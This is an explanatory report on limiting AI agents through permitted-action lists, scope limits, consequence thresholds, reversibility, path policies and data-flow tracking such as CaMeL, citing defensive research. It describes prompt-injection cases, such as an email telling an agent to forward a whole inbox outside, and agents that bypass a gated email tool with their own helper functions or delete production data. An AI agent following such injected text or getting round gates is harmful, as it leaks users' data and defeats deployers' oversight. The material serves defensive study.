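# Limiting AI agents by scope, consequence and reversibility instead of lists of permitted actions

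## Agents that find their own tools, and four ways to limit them

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A language model alone can recommend a share or draft an email, but an agent can also buy the share and send the email. It does this through tools, which are functions, programs or services that it can call to read or change something outside the model. Most agent tools are still for software development, which Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found accounted for 67% of published tools and 90% of downloads.

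The user of an agent asks for a result and leaves the steps to the agent. This makes agents useful but hard to limit, because most results can be reached in several ways, including some that nobody would think to forbid. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from the time of GPT-4, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

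An agent's deployer, the organisation or person that builds it on top of a model and operates it, can limit it in four broad ways. The deployer can list the actions the agent may take, restrict what it may affect, cap how much it may change, or give it more freedom when its actions can be undone.

### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. An ordinary program around the model sends it the goal and a description of each available tool, and runs the tool calls the model writes. The agent also holds credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, that let it use particular accounts and systems.

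Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and tool definitions. The model then outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the program runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model outputs a final message, which may be after hundreds of tool calls.

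In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the file and its tests, edits the file, runs the tests again and reports that all of them pass. The user specified none of these steps. This sequence of steps is the agent's execution path, and it could be different if the same task were run again. GitHub says the program around the model in its coding assistant is "purely mechanical", executing whatever tools the model requests, and that the model determines when to stop.

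A gate is a check outside the model that allows, refuses or refers a proposed action before it runs. Anthropic notes that the model receives a refusal as if it were the tool's result, and then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The gate's designer therefore has to plan for further proposals after a refusal.

An agent's credentials matter as much as its tools. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can access a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool if the user supplies the Google login, or through a tool that runs code if the user supplies access tokens. A deployer who removes only the Drive tool leaves the other two routes open. An agent's granted reach is everything its credentials and network access let it affect. This can be much wider than its authorised scope, which is what the person who set the task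 meant it to affect.

How much an agent can do is also separate from how closely anyone supervises it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* contrasts an agent that has only a calculator and runs unattended all day with one that has many tools and keeps asking its user for guidance. A deployer can therefore block an act altogether, or allow it only after an approval point, where the gate holds the act until a person approves it.

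### Choosing tools, finding them and writing them

In the simplest arrangement, the deployer supplies a fixed set of tools and the model chooses among them. How much freedom this leaves the model depends on the tools. Stein separates narrow-purpose tools, such as one that transfers cryptocurrency, from general-purpose tools, such as control of a web browser or the ability to run arbitrary code. Codex comes with a general-purpose tool, a shell, which runs whatever command line the model writes. A fixed set of tools that includes a shell therefore doesn't fix the set of actions the agent can take. General-purpose tools are also becoming more common. Stein found that tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and general-purpose tools drove that rise. These figures are based on downloads, so they only approximate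 what agents did.

A model can also write a program that combines fixed tools. In an example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a manager asks which team members overspent their travel budget. The model writes one script that fetches the expenses of 20 people, adds up each person's expenses and compares the total with that person's limit. The script processes more than 2,000 expense lines, and the model receives only the two or three names at the end. Each call from the script still reaches the deployer's software as a separate request, so a gate can check it, but the model no longer receives the result of each step before the next one runs.

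The second degree of freedom is that agents can discover tools at run time. They usually do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding, reading about and calling tools. A small program called a server offers one or more tools. The agent's software requests a list from the server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of its inputs. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, and the agent's software sends the call. Stein collected 177,436 public MCP tools created over 16 months. By July 2026, the main MCP software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

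Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server's list of tools may change over time and may differ according to the caller's authorisation, so a deployer who reviewed the list last month has not necessarily reviewed today's. Servers may also attach notes on how a tool behaves, for example that it only reads. The specification requires client software to treat these notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a gate that relied on them would be only as reliable as whoever wrote them. According to Bolin, Codex runs its own shell in a sandbox that limits network access and which folders the shell may write to, but the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own restrictions.

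An agent's search for tools can be limited to a catalogue that the deployer could read in advance. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, for example, reduces the number of tool descriptions a model loads at the start. Five common workplace services can bring 58 tools, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens (the units in which models read text) before any work begins. With tool search, the deployer defines every tool but marks most of them for later loading. The model at first sees a search function and a few common tools. When it needs another tool, it searches, gets three to five matches and calls one. The search can return only tools that the deployer has already defined.

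Searching a catalogue for tools may not widen the range of effects an agent can have. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) examined an agent with 143 tools, 43 visible at the start and 100 available only after a search. The first 43 already covered all ten classes of effect that the study used. This finding is rough, because the agent itself classified the tools from their own descriptions. Servers whose tool lists change are a harder case, because someone has to keep the record of each tool's effects up to date.

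An agent that can run code has a third freedom, which is to write new tools during a task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes a skill, which describes a procedure, from a tool, which is a program the agent can call. The agent in *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with only a command line and writes its own tools as it works, where a tool is any script it can run. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026) more strictly defines a tool as a named program that joins the agent's available actions and stays there across tasks. The stricter sense matters more to a deployer because the agent can use a retained tool in later tasks for which nobody reviewed it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) lists such lasting tools, along with an agent's ability to modify its own prompts, among the differences between agents and earlier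 software. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that even strong models struggled to produce a precise tool in a single attempt.

All this undermines the idea of a complete list of actions. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that a software vendor cannot list every kind of action an agent might take, even in principle, because the customer defines the tools and the model chooses among them. Once the agent also writes tools, the customer has much the same problem.

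### Four limits

A permitted-action list limits an agent to certain kinds of tool calls, and any other call is refused. An agent allowed only to read and search files cannot edit one, however good the reason. Some products use similar terms for weaker settings. In Anthropic's developer kit, the "allowed tools" setting approves the listed tools in advance, but the agent can still use other tools with permission. A deployer who wants a true permitted-action list must make sure that all other calls are refused.

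A scope limit sets which systems, data and people an agent may affect, and for how long, whatever actions it uses. If a folder is out of scope, the agent may not delete it with a shell command, a file-editing tool or a script it wrote itself. The limit covers people because control over a resource often affects someone other than the user. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that access to a shared calendar does not give an agent authority to cancel another person's meeting.

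A consequence threshold limits the size of an effect, such as the amount of money moved or the number of records changed, beyond which the agent must stop or ask. The limit applies whatever kind of action causes the effect. A consequence threshold is easy to confuse with a cap on the agent's running costs, which Anthropic also offers, but that cap would not stop an agent that wiped a database using a few cents of computing.

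An action is reversible if the people responsible can restore the previous state with the means they have. A rule based on reversibility lets the agent take reversible actions on its own, and forbids irreversible ones or requires a person to approve them. Reversibility is often a matter of degree. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates a draft written for a person to review as fully reversible, a block on a payment card as partially reversible, and a message to a customer as hard to reverse. Some effects cannot be exactly undone, only compensated for, as with a refund.

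A deployer might want more than one of these limits because each can miss actions that another would block. An agent that shops for groceries needs permission to buy things, so a list that allows purchases would also let it buy the flight to Japan. A spending ceiling suited to groceries would block the flight, but not a tactless email to a neighbour, which costs nothing and can't be unsent. The financial-services profiles combine limits in this way. They grade twelve classes of act, from reading data to creating further agents, by reversibility and consequence together, then give each agent a set of permitted classes and a set of prohibited ones. Shavit and colleagues favour several layers of protection, but warn that deployers must weigh each restriction against the usefulness it takes away, and that a person who has to approve many decisions quickly will consider each one less carefully.

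### The cloud-bill example

In this invented example, a company rents computing from a cloud provider for $12,000 a month and asks an agent to cut the bill by 20%, or $2,400. The agent finds 60 unattached storage volumes, which are virtual disks that no machine is using. The provider still charges $40 a month for each, so deleting all 60 would meet the target exactly.

The volumes belong to either a testing project or the production project, which runs the company's live service. Three of the volumes each hold the only copy of a set of records that would cost $200,000 to recreate.

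| Project | Unattached volumes | Volumes holding the only copy of records |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 48 | 1 |
| Production | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 3 |

The agent has a command line and a single credential, which reaches both projects.

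## Permitted-action lists: what they guarantee and what they cost

A permitted-action list, which security engineers usually call an allowlist, is a set of rules. Each rule names a tool and may add conditions on its arguments, the values the agent fills in when it calls the tool. The gate refuses any call that no rule allows, so whoever writes the list has to foresee the useful calls but not the harmful ones.

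A forbidden-action list, or denylist, has the opposite default and lets a call run unless it matches a rule. The difference matters most when the agent proposes something the list's author never considered. For example, if a server added a tool yesterday, a permitted-action list blocks calls to it, while a forbidden-action list lets them through.

Role-based permissions tie access to an identity. A storage administrator's account, for example, can delete any volume at any time because administrators sometimes need to. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sapien*, a Google study, that permissions fixed in advance don't suit a general-purpose agent. Sending money is right if the user asked the agent to refund someone, but it is theft if the user asked for a summary of an inbox. A fixed permission has to allow both or neither. A permitted-action list can instead be written for each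 task, which brings it closer to least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its task needs.

An instruction in the prompt, such as "never change a basic-economy booking", leaves compliance to the model. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how well this works on a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. When the airline's policy was only in the prompt, 66.3% of the agent's state-changing calls broke it, compared with 2.6% when a gate enforced rules derived from the same policy. The 66.3% figure uses a strict reading of when the customer must confirm a change, and a looser reading gives 36.8%. The agent ran on a fairly small model, with 26 billion parameters, but a 70-billion-parameter model broke the policy more often without the gate, at 86.9%.

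### How the gate checks a call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The task is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the agent reads, which the model may follow as if it came from the user. In this example, the model follows it and proposes a call to the email tool.

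The gate receives the call as a tool name and a set of arguments, and looks up the rules for that tool. It tests rules that forbid before rules that allow, so a prohibition overrides any conflicting permission. For each rule, it checks whether the arguments meet the conditions. If no rule applies, it refuses the call. In the example, the list has no rule for sending email, so the gate refuses and returns an error with a reminder of the user's task. The model then posts the summary to Slack, which a rule allows if the recipient is the user.

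A gate can also reject calls that don't fit a tool's definition, such as those with a missing field. *LEANGUARD* (2026) counted 551 of these invalid calls in its tests, and 572 unauthorised calls. In many of the unauthorised calls, the agent changed a record without the customer's confirmation or acted on something the customer didn't own. A list of tool names alone would not stop these, because the fault is in how the agent used the tool.

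The last step is to keep a log. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program that separates the model's proposals from what the host computer executes, and records decisions and outcomes so that the owner can replay them. Without such a record, the owner may not be able to tell which call caused a failure. Logging refusals is also useful, because repeated refusals of the same harmless call suggest that the list is missing an entry.

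The check has to run outside the model because text that leads the model to propose a bad call could also lead it to approve one. Ordinary code that compares a call with a rule is not vulnerable to this, provided the agent cannot alter the rules. *Agenra* (2026) makes it an explicit condition that the agent may request calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals. Keeping the rules in a file that the agent can edit violates this condition.

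An outside check also lets an operator change the limits without changing the agent. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for a separate layer in robots, whose limits differ between a simulation and a room with people. This layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions in simulated trials. Rival designs that also checked actions before execution stopped them equally well, so the result supports outside checks in general more than that particular design.

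### Progent: a new list for each task

Writing a list by hand for every request would take longer than many of the tasks. In Progent, a language model writes the first list from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a particular tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, and specifies what happens after a refusal. One sample rule allows the Slack tool only when the recipient is "alice".

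Tasks often need tools that weren't mentioned in the request, so a model can propose changes to the list during the task. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the calls allowed before and after each change. If the new list allows nothing that the old one blocked, the change takes effect immediately. Any other change needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can't grow, even if an attacker has manipulated the model that proposes the changes.

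Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with injected instructions. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test simulated a careless user who approved every expansion of the list. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the protection came from the first list, which reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% without any updates. When a security-minded person reviewed the first list and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval. According to Yu and colleagues, the share of tasks completed in the automatic setting fell from 79.4% to 76.3%.

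In an independent test, Yu and colleagues got less favourable results. They ran the automatic version of Progent on the banking tasks, using a smaller open model both to act as the agent and to write the lists. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. The size of this second drop is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks, and Yu and colleagues were comparing Progent with their own system. Their explanation of the attacks that still succeeded is convincing. Twelve of these 16 attacks came from two requests to pay a bill, one of them worded "pay the bill, like last month". Neither request named the recipient's account, so a list derived from the request could not restrict the recipient, and it allowed the attacker's account number.

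*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete, and that hostile text could cause an update to loosen them. The solver's check protects against such loosening only if whoever approves expansions of the permissions sometimes rejects them.

### AgentSpec: rules against known dangers

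*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language that works more like a forbidden-action list, because a call that triggers no rule goes ahead. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. One sample rule is triggered by a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so prompts the user to confirm.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. For an agent that writes code, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files, and report that their rules caught over 90% of the unsafe code. For a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, and completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. The rules also kept a simulated self-driving car within the law in all eight scenarios. However, they wrote the code agent's rules from descriptions of the same risk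 categories they then tested, so the code agent's result shows that such rules can stop dangers somebody has described but is little evidence about other dangers.

Rules written by a language model showed the weakness of this approach more directly. OpenAI's o1 model was given a tenth of the risky coding cases and wrote rules that caught 87.26% of the rest. The rules missed some cases because they covered only the sensitive files named in the examples, not similar ones. The model also wrote a rule that was too broad. Given the guideline that the robot should not pour liquids where this would be unsafe, it banned pouring altogether, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

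### How much protection comes from the list itself

Systems like Progent combine several kinds of rule, so their overall results don't show what a simple list of tools achieves. Doron Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, added the checks one at a time. A model wrote a plan for each of 76 AgentDojo tasks, and a program checked recorded calls against the plan, first by tool name only, then by name and arguments, and finally by name, arguments and order.

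| Rules applied | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks with a blocked call | Ordinary tasks with a blocked or flagged call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tool names | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tool names and arguments | 5.5% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| Tool names, arguments and order | 3.3% | 31.1% | 40.4% |

The list of names accounted for most of the reduction in attacks. Conditions on arguments roughly halved the remaining attacks, but doubled the share of ordinary tasks in which the program blocked a call or flagged one for review. Rules about order added little protection relative to their drawbacks.

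These figures come from replaying old recordings, which biases them in two directions. A live agent might get around a refusal and complete the attack, or might adapt and finish a task that the replay counts as blocked. The recorded agent also used a 2024 model, which was unusually easy to fool. When Doron Shavit tried a newer model without any defence, it followed none of 20 injected instructions. The study is therefore better evidence of how the rules compare with each other than of how much danger current agents face.

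Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controls the model completely, so their results do not depend on how easily the model can be manipulated. They then checked whether the list still allowed any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a list of tool names written for each task ruled out between 82.7% and 86.8% of attacks, depending on which model wrote it. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer office and software tasks, it ruled out only 32.4%, because the attacks misused tools that the task needed and the list therefore had to allow. Sapien's own rules ruled out 64.6%, because they can refer to what the agent has already read. For example, a rule for paying an invoice can require the amount to match an invoice the agent has opened.

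### The case for lists

The best argument for a permitted-action list is that its guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Even an attacker who completely controls the model cannot use a tool that the list leaves out. The model also cannot use such a tool by mistake or as part of a shortcut it has invented. Training and prompting currently offer no comparable guarantee.

A list is also predictable, because the same call under the same rules always gets the same result. A security team can read the rules before the agent starts, and software can check them for errors or compare two versions. After an incident, the log shows which rule allowed a call. None of this requires understanding why the model proposed the call.

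The checks take very little time. Doron Shavit's program took a median of 5.7 millionths of a second per call. AgentSpec's checks took a few thousandths of a second, while the code agent's runs averaged 25 seconds. Writing a list for each task is slower. In the Toolathlon tests, a model took an average of 28 seconds to write a list of tool names, though this happens only once per task.

Finally, a list fails closed, meaning that the gate blocks whatever the list's author overlooked. This is valuable for agents that find new tools, because a new tool stays unusable until someone adds it to the list. But the guarantee only covers calls that pass through the gate, and Progent's simplest installation, which sits between the agent and outside servers, doesn't cover tools built into the agent. The list also allows any value for an argument it doesn't mention. In Doron Shavit's study, 61.2% of the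 steps in the generated plans had no condition on arguments. One of Sapien's generated rules had a misspelled argument name, which left the real argument unrestricted.

### Upkeep and refused work

The most visible drawback of a permitted-action list is that it blocks legitimate work. At least 15% of the ordinary tasks in Doron Shavit's study needed a tool that the plan had left out. Tiffany and colleagues describe a task in which the user asked an agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The model that wrote the permitted-action list left out the email-sending tool because the user had not mentioned sending email. One item called for a reply, so the task failed. Refusals can also waste time. On Toolathlon, some agents kept asking for a missing tool until they reached a limit of 200 retries.

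Some of this blocking is avoidable. Doron Shavit found that letting the agent freely read the user's own files, messages and calendar cut the share of ordinary tasks with a blocked call from 16.2% to 8.8%, without letting more attacks reach a harmful step. This only works if someone has correctly identified which tools only read data. A tool that fetches web pages can also leak a secret, because the agent can put the secret in the page address. When Shavit exempted that tool too, more attacks succeeded.

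Someone also has to decide which tools belong on the list. In its most detailed vetting, *ToolGuardian* (2026) rejected seven of eight malicious tools, but it also rejected two of eight harmless ones and accepted the other six only with restrictions. One of the rejected tools was an ordinary administrative program that could run code and capture the screen, abilities that administrators and attackers both need.

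The rules can be faulty. Yu and colleagues had a model turn written company policies into rules, and found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. One policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers, until the customer was authenticated, so no conversation could start. A human clerk would notice the mistake, but a gate enforces the rule as written. Yu and colleagues caught such defects by automatically checking each rule against the tools' definitions.

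A list that was right when written can become wrong later. If a supplier changes its bank account, a rule naming the old account blocks the correct payment and allows the wrong one. A server can also change what a tool does without changing its name, so the old entry then permits behaviour that nobody reviewed. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries also warn about outdated allow lists. Writing a new list for each task reduces this problem, but then a model writes the rules and often nobody reads them.

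### One entry that permits almost everything

The most serious weakness of a permitted-action list is that it handles broad tools poorly. A rule can restrict the recipient and amount in a tool for sending money, but a tool that runs Python code has only one argument, the code. The gate would have to work out what an arbitrary program will do, and Tiffany and colleagues accept that conditions on arguments cannot do this. In their Toolathlon tests, they banned the Python tool and allowed only specified commands on the command line, such as a text search. This kept the rules meaningful but made a handful of tasks harder or impossible.

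Searching the code for dangerous commands is a weak substitute. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by looking for the standard delete command in the program text. But Python has several other ways to delete a file, and a program can assemble the command from pieces while it runs. The rule's author therefore has to list bad actions, and the list will have gaps.

Browsers raise the same difficulty. When an agent controls a screen, its calls are mostly clicks and keystrokes, and a click at the same position could open an article or confirm a purchase, depending on the page. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot yet handle such agents, and suggest that future rules might confine clicks to part of the screen.

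A deployer can supply many narrow tools instead of broad ones, but this gives up much of what makes agents useful and goes against the trend towards general-purpose tools that Stein measured. Even with narrow tools, the list only checks whether each call is allowed, so a series of permitted calls can still produce a forbidden result.

### The list applied to the cloud bill

If the list in the cloud-bill example permits only tools that read the bill and describe storage volumes, the agent can find and report the 60 unattached volumes but cannot delete them. The bill stays at $12,000, and the task fails.

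If the company adds the delete tool to the list, the agent can save the full $2,400 a month. Every deletion matches the same entry, so the gate correctly applies the list when it allows all 60. These include deletions of the 12 volumes in the production project and of the three that hold the only copies of records, which would cost $600,000 to recreate.

The company could add a condition that names the volumes the agent may delete. Somebody would first have to inspect all 60 and decide which are safe to lose, which is most of the work the company hoped to hand over. The company would also have to remove the agent's command line from the list, or restrict it to a few harmless commands, because otherwise the agent could delete any volume with a typed command and the credential it already holds.

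## Why permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result

Even a list of narrow, well-written rules has a weakness, because it checks actions one at a time. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms come from a sequence of actions, none of which is harmful alone.
2. A permitted-action list checks each call separately.
3. An agent that combines tools for itself produces sequences that nobody has reviewed.
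4. Therefore, a list of harmless calls does not guarantee a harmless result.

Harmful sequences of harmless steps are easy to find. *Mind the GAP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to query both a list of patients and a medication database, but can combine the answers to produce information it should not have. *ChainCaps* (2026) uses the term "permission laundering" for a similar problem, in which restricted data reaches a place it should not after an agent rewrites it or mixes it with other data. *Mind the GAP* also cites an earlier study in which attackers combined harmless calls into harmful sequences with a success rate above 90%. That figure is for deliberate attacks and does not show how often an ordinary agent causes such harm by accident.

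The second premise is true of simple lists but not of every rule-based gate. A condition on a call's arguments still concerns only that call, but Sapien's rule for paying invoices requires the agent to have opened the invoice first. The argument therefore applies only to lists whose rules don't depend on earlier steps.

The third premise depends on the tools. With ten tools there are a million possible sequences of six calls, too many for anyone to read. A program can sometimes check them instead, and Tiffany and colleagues used one to search for harmful sequences that a list still allowed. This requires a known set of tools with known effects. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that increasingly discover tools and combine them across organisations, which makes such a check much harder.

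A list of permitted actions can still block a harmful sequence by leaving out one step that the sequence needs. An agent that can read a customer database but can't send anything outside the company cannot leak the database. But useful work often needs every step. An agent that prepares a quarterly report may have to read customer records and then email the report to someone outside the company.

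### Policies on paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose that a gate should judge each step in the light of the steps before it. They define an execution path as a series of steps, each with a type, an input and an output. A step can be a call to a language model, a call to a tool, or the delegation of work to another agent. Before the agent takes a new step, the gate evaluates a set of policies, each of which is a function:

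π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including registered details such as its purpose and owner. P is the path so far. The proposed step, s\*, has a type and an input but no output yet. Σ is the state of the organisation, including facts about other agents, such as which kinds of data each has accessed. The function returns the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

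Access control is a special case of this function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) = 0 if the type of s\* is on A's list of allowed actions, and 1 otherwise.

The path P and the organisation's state Σ have no effect on the result. Neither does the input to the proposed step, unless the list sets conditions on arguments, as Progent's does. An agent permitted to send email gets the same answer whether it has just read public web pages or salary records. An instruction in a prompt makes some paths less likely but doesn't block any, so it is not a policy of this kind.

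Kaptein and colleagues apply this to an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the organisation. Neither step is a violation in itself, but together they may leak data. Their policy gives each data source a sensitivity rating and records the highest rating the agent has reached. When the agent proposes to send something outside, the policy divides that rating by the maximum possible. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the customer database has a rating of 8:

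| Path so far | Proposed step | Access control | Path policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data read | Email someone outside | 0 | 0 |
| Customer database read | Email a colleague | 0 | 0 |
| Customer database read | Email someone outside | 0 | 0.8 |

The gate can then allow the email, pause the agent or block the step, depending on thresholds the organisation sets. During a pause, the gate might request a person's approval or give the agent a hint about how to comply. The gate can store a few values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether a person has approved the task, instead of rereading the whole path at each step.

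The organisation's state matters when several agents are involved. In another of their examples, a financial firm must keep its advisory work separate from its trading. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but information may cross the barrier between the two departments, and a gate that checks only one agent's path could miss this.

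If several policies apply, the gate combines their results into one score, v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which is meant to be the probability that the step violates at least one of them. Two policies that return 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of 0.9. The formula treats the violations as independent, which is doubtful when several policies concern the same email. Many low scores can also add up to a high one. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a score of 0.64, which might be enough to block a step that no single policy would block. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that organisations log a new policy's scores for a while before enforcing it.

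The paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiment. Two of its authors, Kaptein and Khan, are affiliated with Kyvvu, which develops a gate of this kind, and the paper uses Kyvvu's product as its example. The central point doesn't depend on an experiment, because a rule about earlier steps can't be applied without information about them. But the paper offers no data for its claim that the checks would add only a modest delay. Nobody has yet calibrated the product's severity scores against actual violations, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80 out of 100 such emails would be leaks.

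The email policy is also crude because it depends on what the agent has read, not on what the email contains. Once the agent has read the customer database, an email ordering lunch from a caterer scores 0.8 too.

### When a program can check permissions in advance

Computer scientists studied what a series of permitted steps could lead to long before AI agents existed. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether a program could work out in advance if access rights might spread to someone who should not have them.

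The model is a table of rights. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object, such as the right to read it. Commands change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a fixed series of basic operations. Each operation adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. One sample command lets a file's owner give another program the right to read the file.

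In this model, a starting table is "safe" for a right if no series of commands can add that right to a cell that did not already contain it. An owner can always share a file, so the person running the test first removes trusted subjects from the table to get a useful answer.

Harrison and colleagues proved that safety is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the correct answer for every system of this kind. Their proof builds a simple computer, a Turing machine, out of the table. A chain of subjects serves as the machine's memory, the rights in the cells serve as its symbols, and each command carries out one step of its computation. A certain right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether that will happen.

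This result doesn't apply to some restricted systems. If every command performs just one basic operation, an algorithm can always decide safety, although Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. Safety is also decidable if no command can create subjects or objects, but the calculation may take too long to be practical. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer-security textbook, describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder published in the same year, in which the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size.

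In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper. One was in a proof about single-operation commands. The proof assumed that deletions could be ignored, but they can matter because, under the paper's definition, a right leaks if a subject loses it and then gets it back. The other error was in an argument connecting two versions of the safety question. They repaired the proof, and the main result still holds. It also holds under a definition they find more sensible, which asks whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start.

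The theorem is relevant to an agent that can create accounts, issue access tokens and grant permissions, as an agent that administers cloud services might. But it only rules out a single method that works for all systems, so a security team may still be able to prove that its own system is safe. The theorem does not prevent a team from checking the permissions of an agent that cannot create accounts or change anyone's rights. It also does not cover harms that leave access rights unchanged, such as an agent emailing out a file that it was allowed to read. Harrison and colleagues said their result should not discourage people who verify operating systems.

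### Agents that write their own functions

A new tool can combine several steps into one, which makes the sequence harder to check. In *DynaSaur*, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2024) built an early agent that creates its own tools, writing actions as Python functions and keeping them for reuse. They objected to fixed sets of actions because these restrict what an agent can plan and do, and because people have to think of and program every action. The agent did better on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, when it could write functions, but Nguyen and colleagues advised against deploying it in the real world.

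Later agents, such as *Live-SWE-agent*, also write their own tools, but DynaSaur is still a simple example of why this is hard to control. Suppose an agent writes a function called "prepare report" that reads a database, summarises the records and emails the summary. If the gate checks only the call to "prepare report", it treats all three actions as one step.

A policy on paths has the same problem. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that their gate cannot detect a violation inside a generated script unless the computer running the script reports each operation separately. They also describe an agent that writes a helper function to send email directly, bypassing the email tool that the gate controls. Anthropic's arrangement partly solves this by sending each tool call from a script to the deployer's software as a separate request. This covers calls to the supplied tools, but not anything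 else the script can reach with its own credentials or network access.

A deployer can forbid the agent from writing tools or running code. Every step is then a call to a known tool, which the gate can check and the log can record. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that high-risk deployments either limit code execution in this way or confine it to a sandbox. But without code, the agent is less efficient. In the travel-budget example, the model would have to read every expense line itself. The ban also doesn't solve the basic problem, because an agent can still read a database and send an email using two ordinary tools the deployer supplied.

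### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow tracking is a more precise defence. It labels each piece of data and keeps the labels attached as the agent copies, combines or rewrites the data. The best-known version for agents is CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind that Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*.

CaMeL uses two language models. The first turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short Python program, before it reads anything untrusted. The second has no tools. It reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, and extracts the values the plan needs. If an email contains an attacker's instruction, the second model might extract the wrong value, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

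An ordinary program, the interpreter, then runs the plan. It labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. One policy allows the agent to change a password only if the new password came from a trusted source. Labels also handle the lunch order better than a sensitivity score for the whole path. A summary of customer records keeps the records' restrictions, so the interpreter blocks the agent from emailing it outside, but it allows the lunch order because that contains nothing from the database.

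*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent in a sandbox that permits email can still be tricked into sending out sensitive data. The CaMeL defense is a large improvement on a list that simply allows email. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it stopped nearly all the prompt injections in the AgentDojo benchmark and completed a comparable share of tasks.

Other tests have been less favourable. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks, and it completed only 49. CaMeL blocked at least 17 tasks for security reasons. Another 22 failed, both with CaMeL alone and with the researchers' extension of it, because the plan did not do what the user wanted. The comparison did not include an unprotected agent, so it does not show how many of the failures CaMeL caused. Nikolaou and colleagues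 think a stronger model would write better plans, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also expects CaMeL to reduce task completion less as models get better at planning and writing code.

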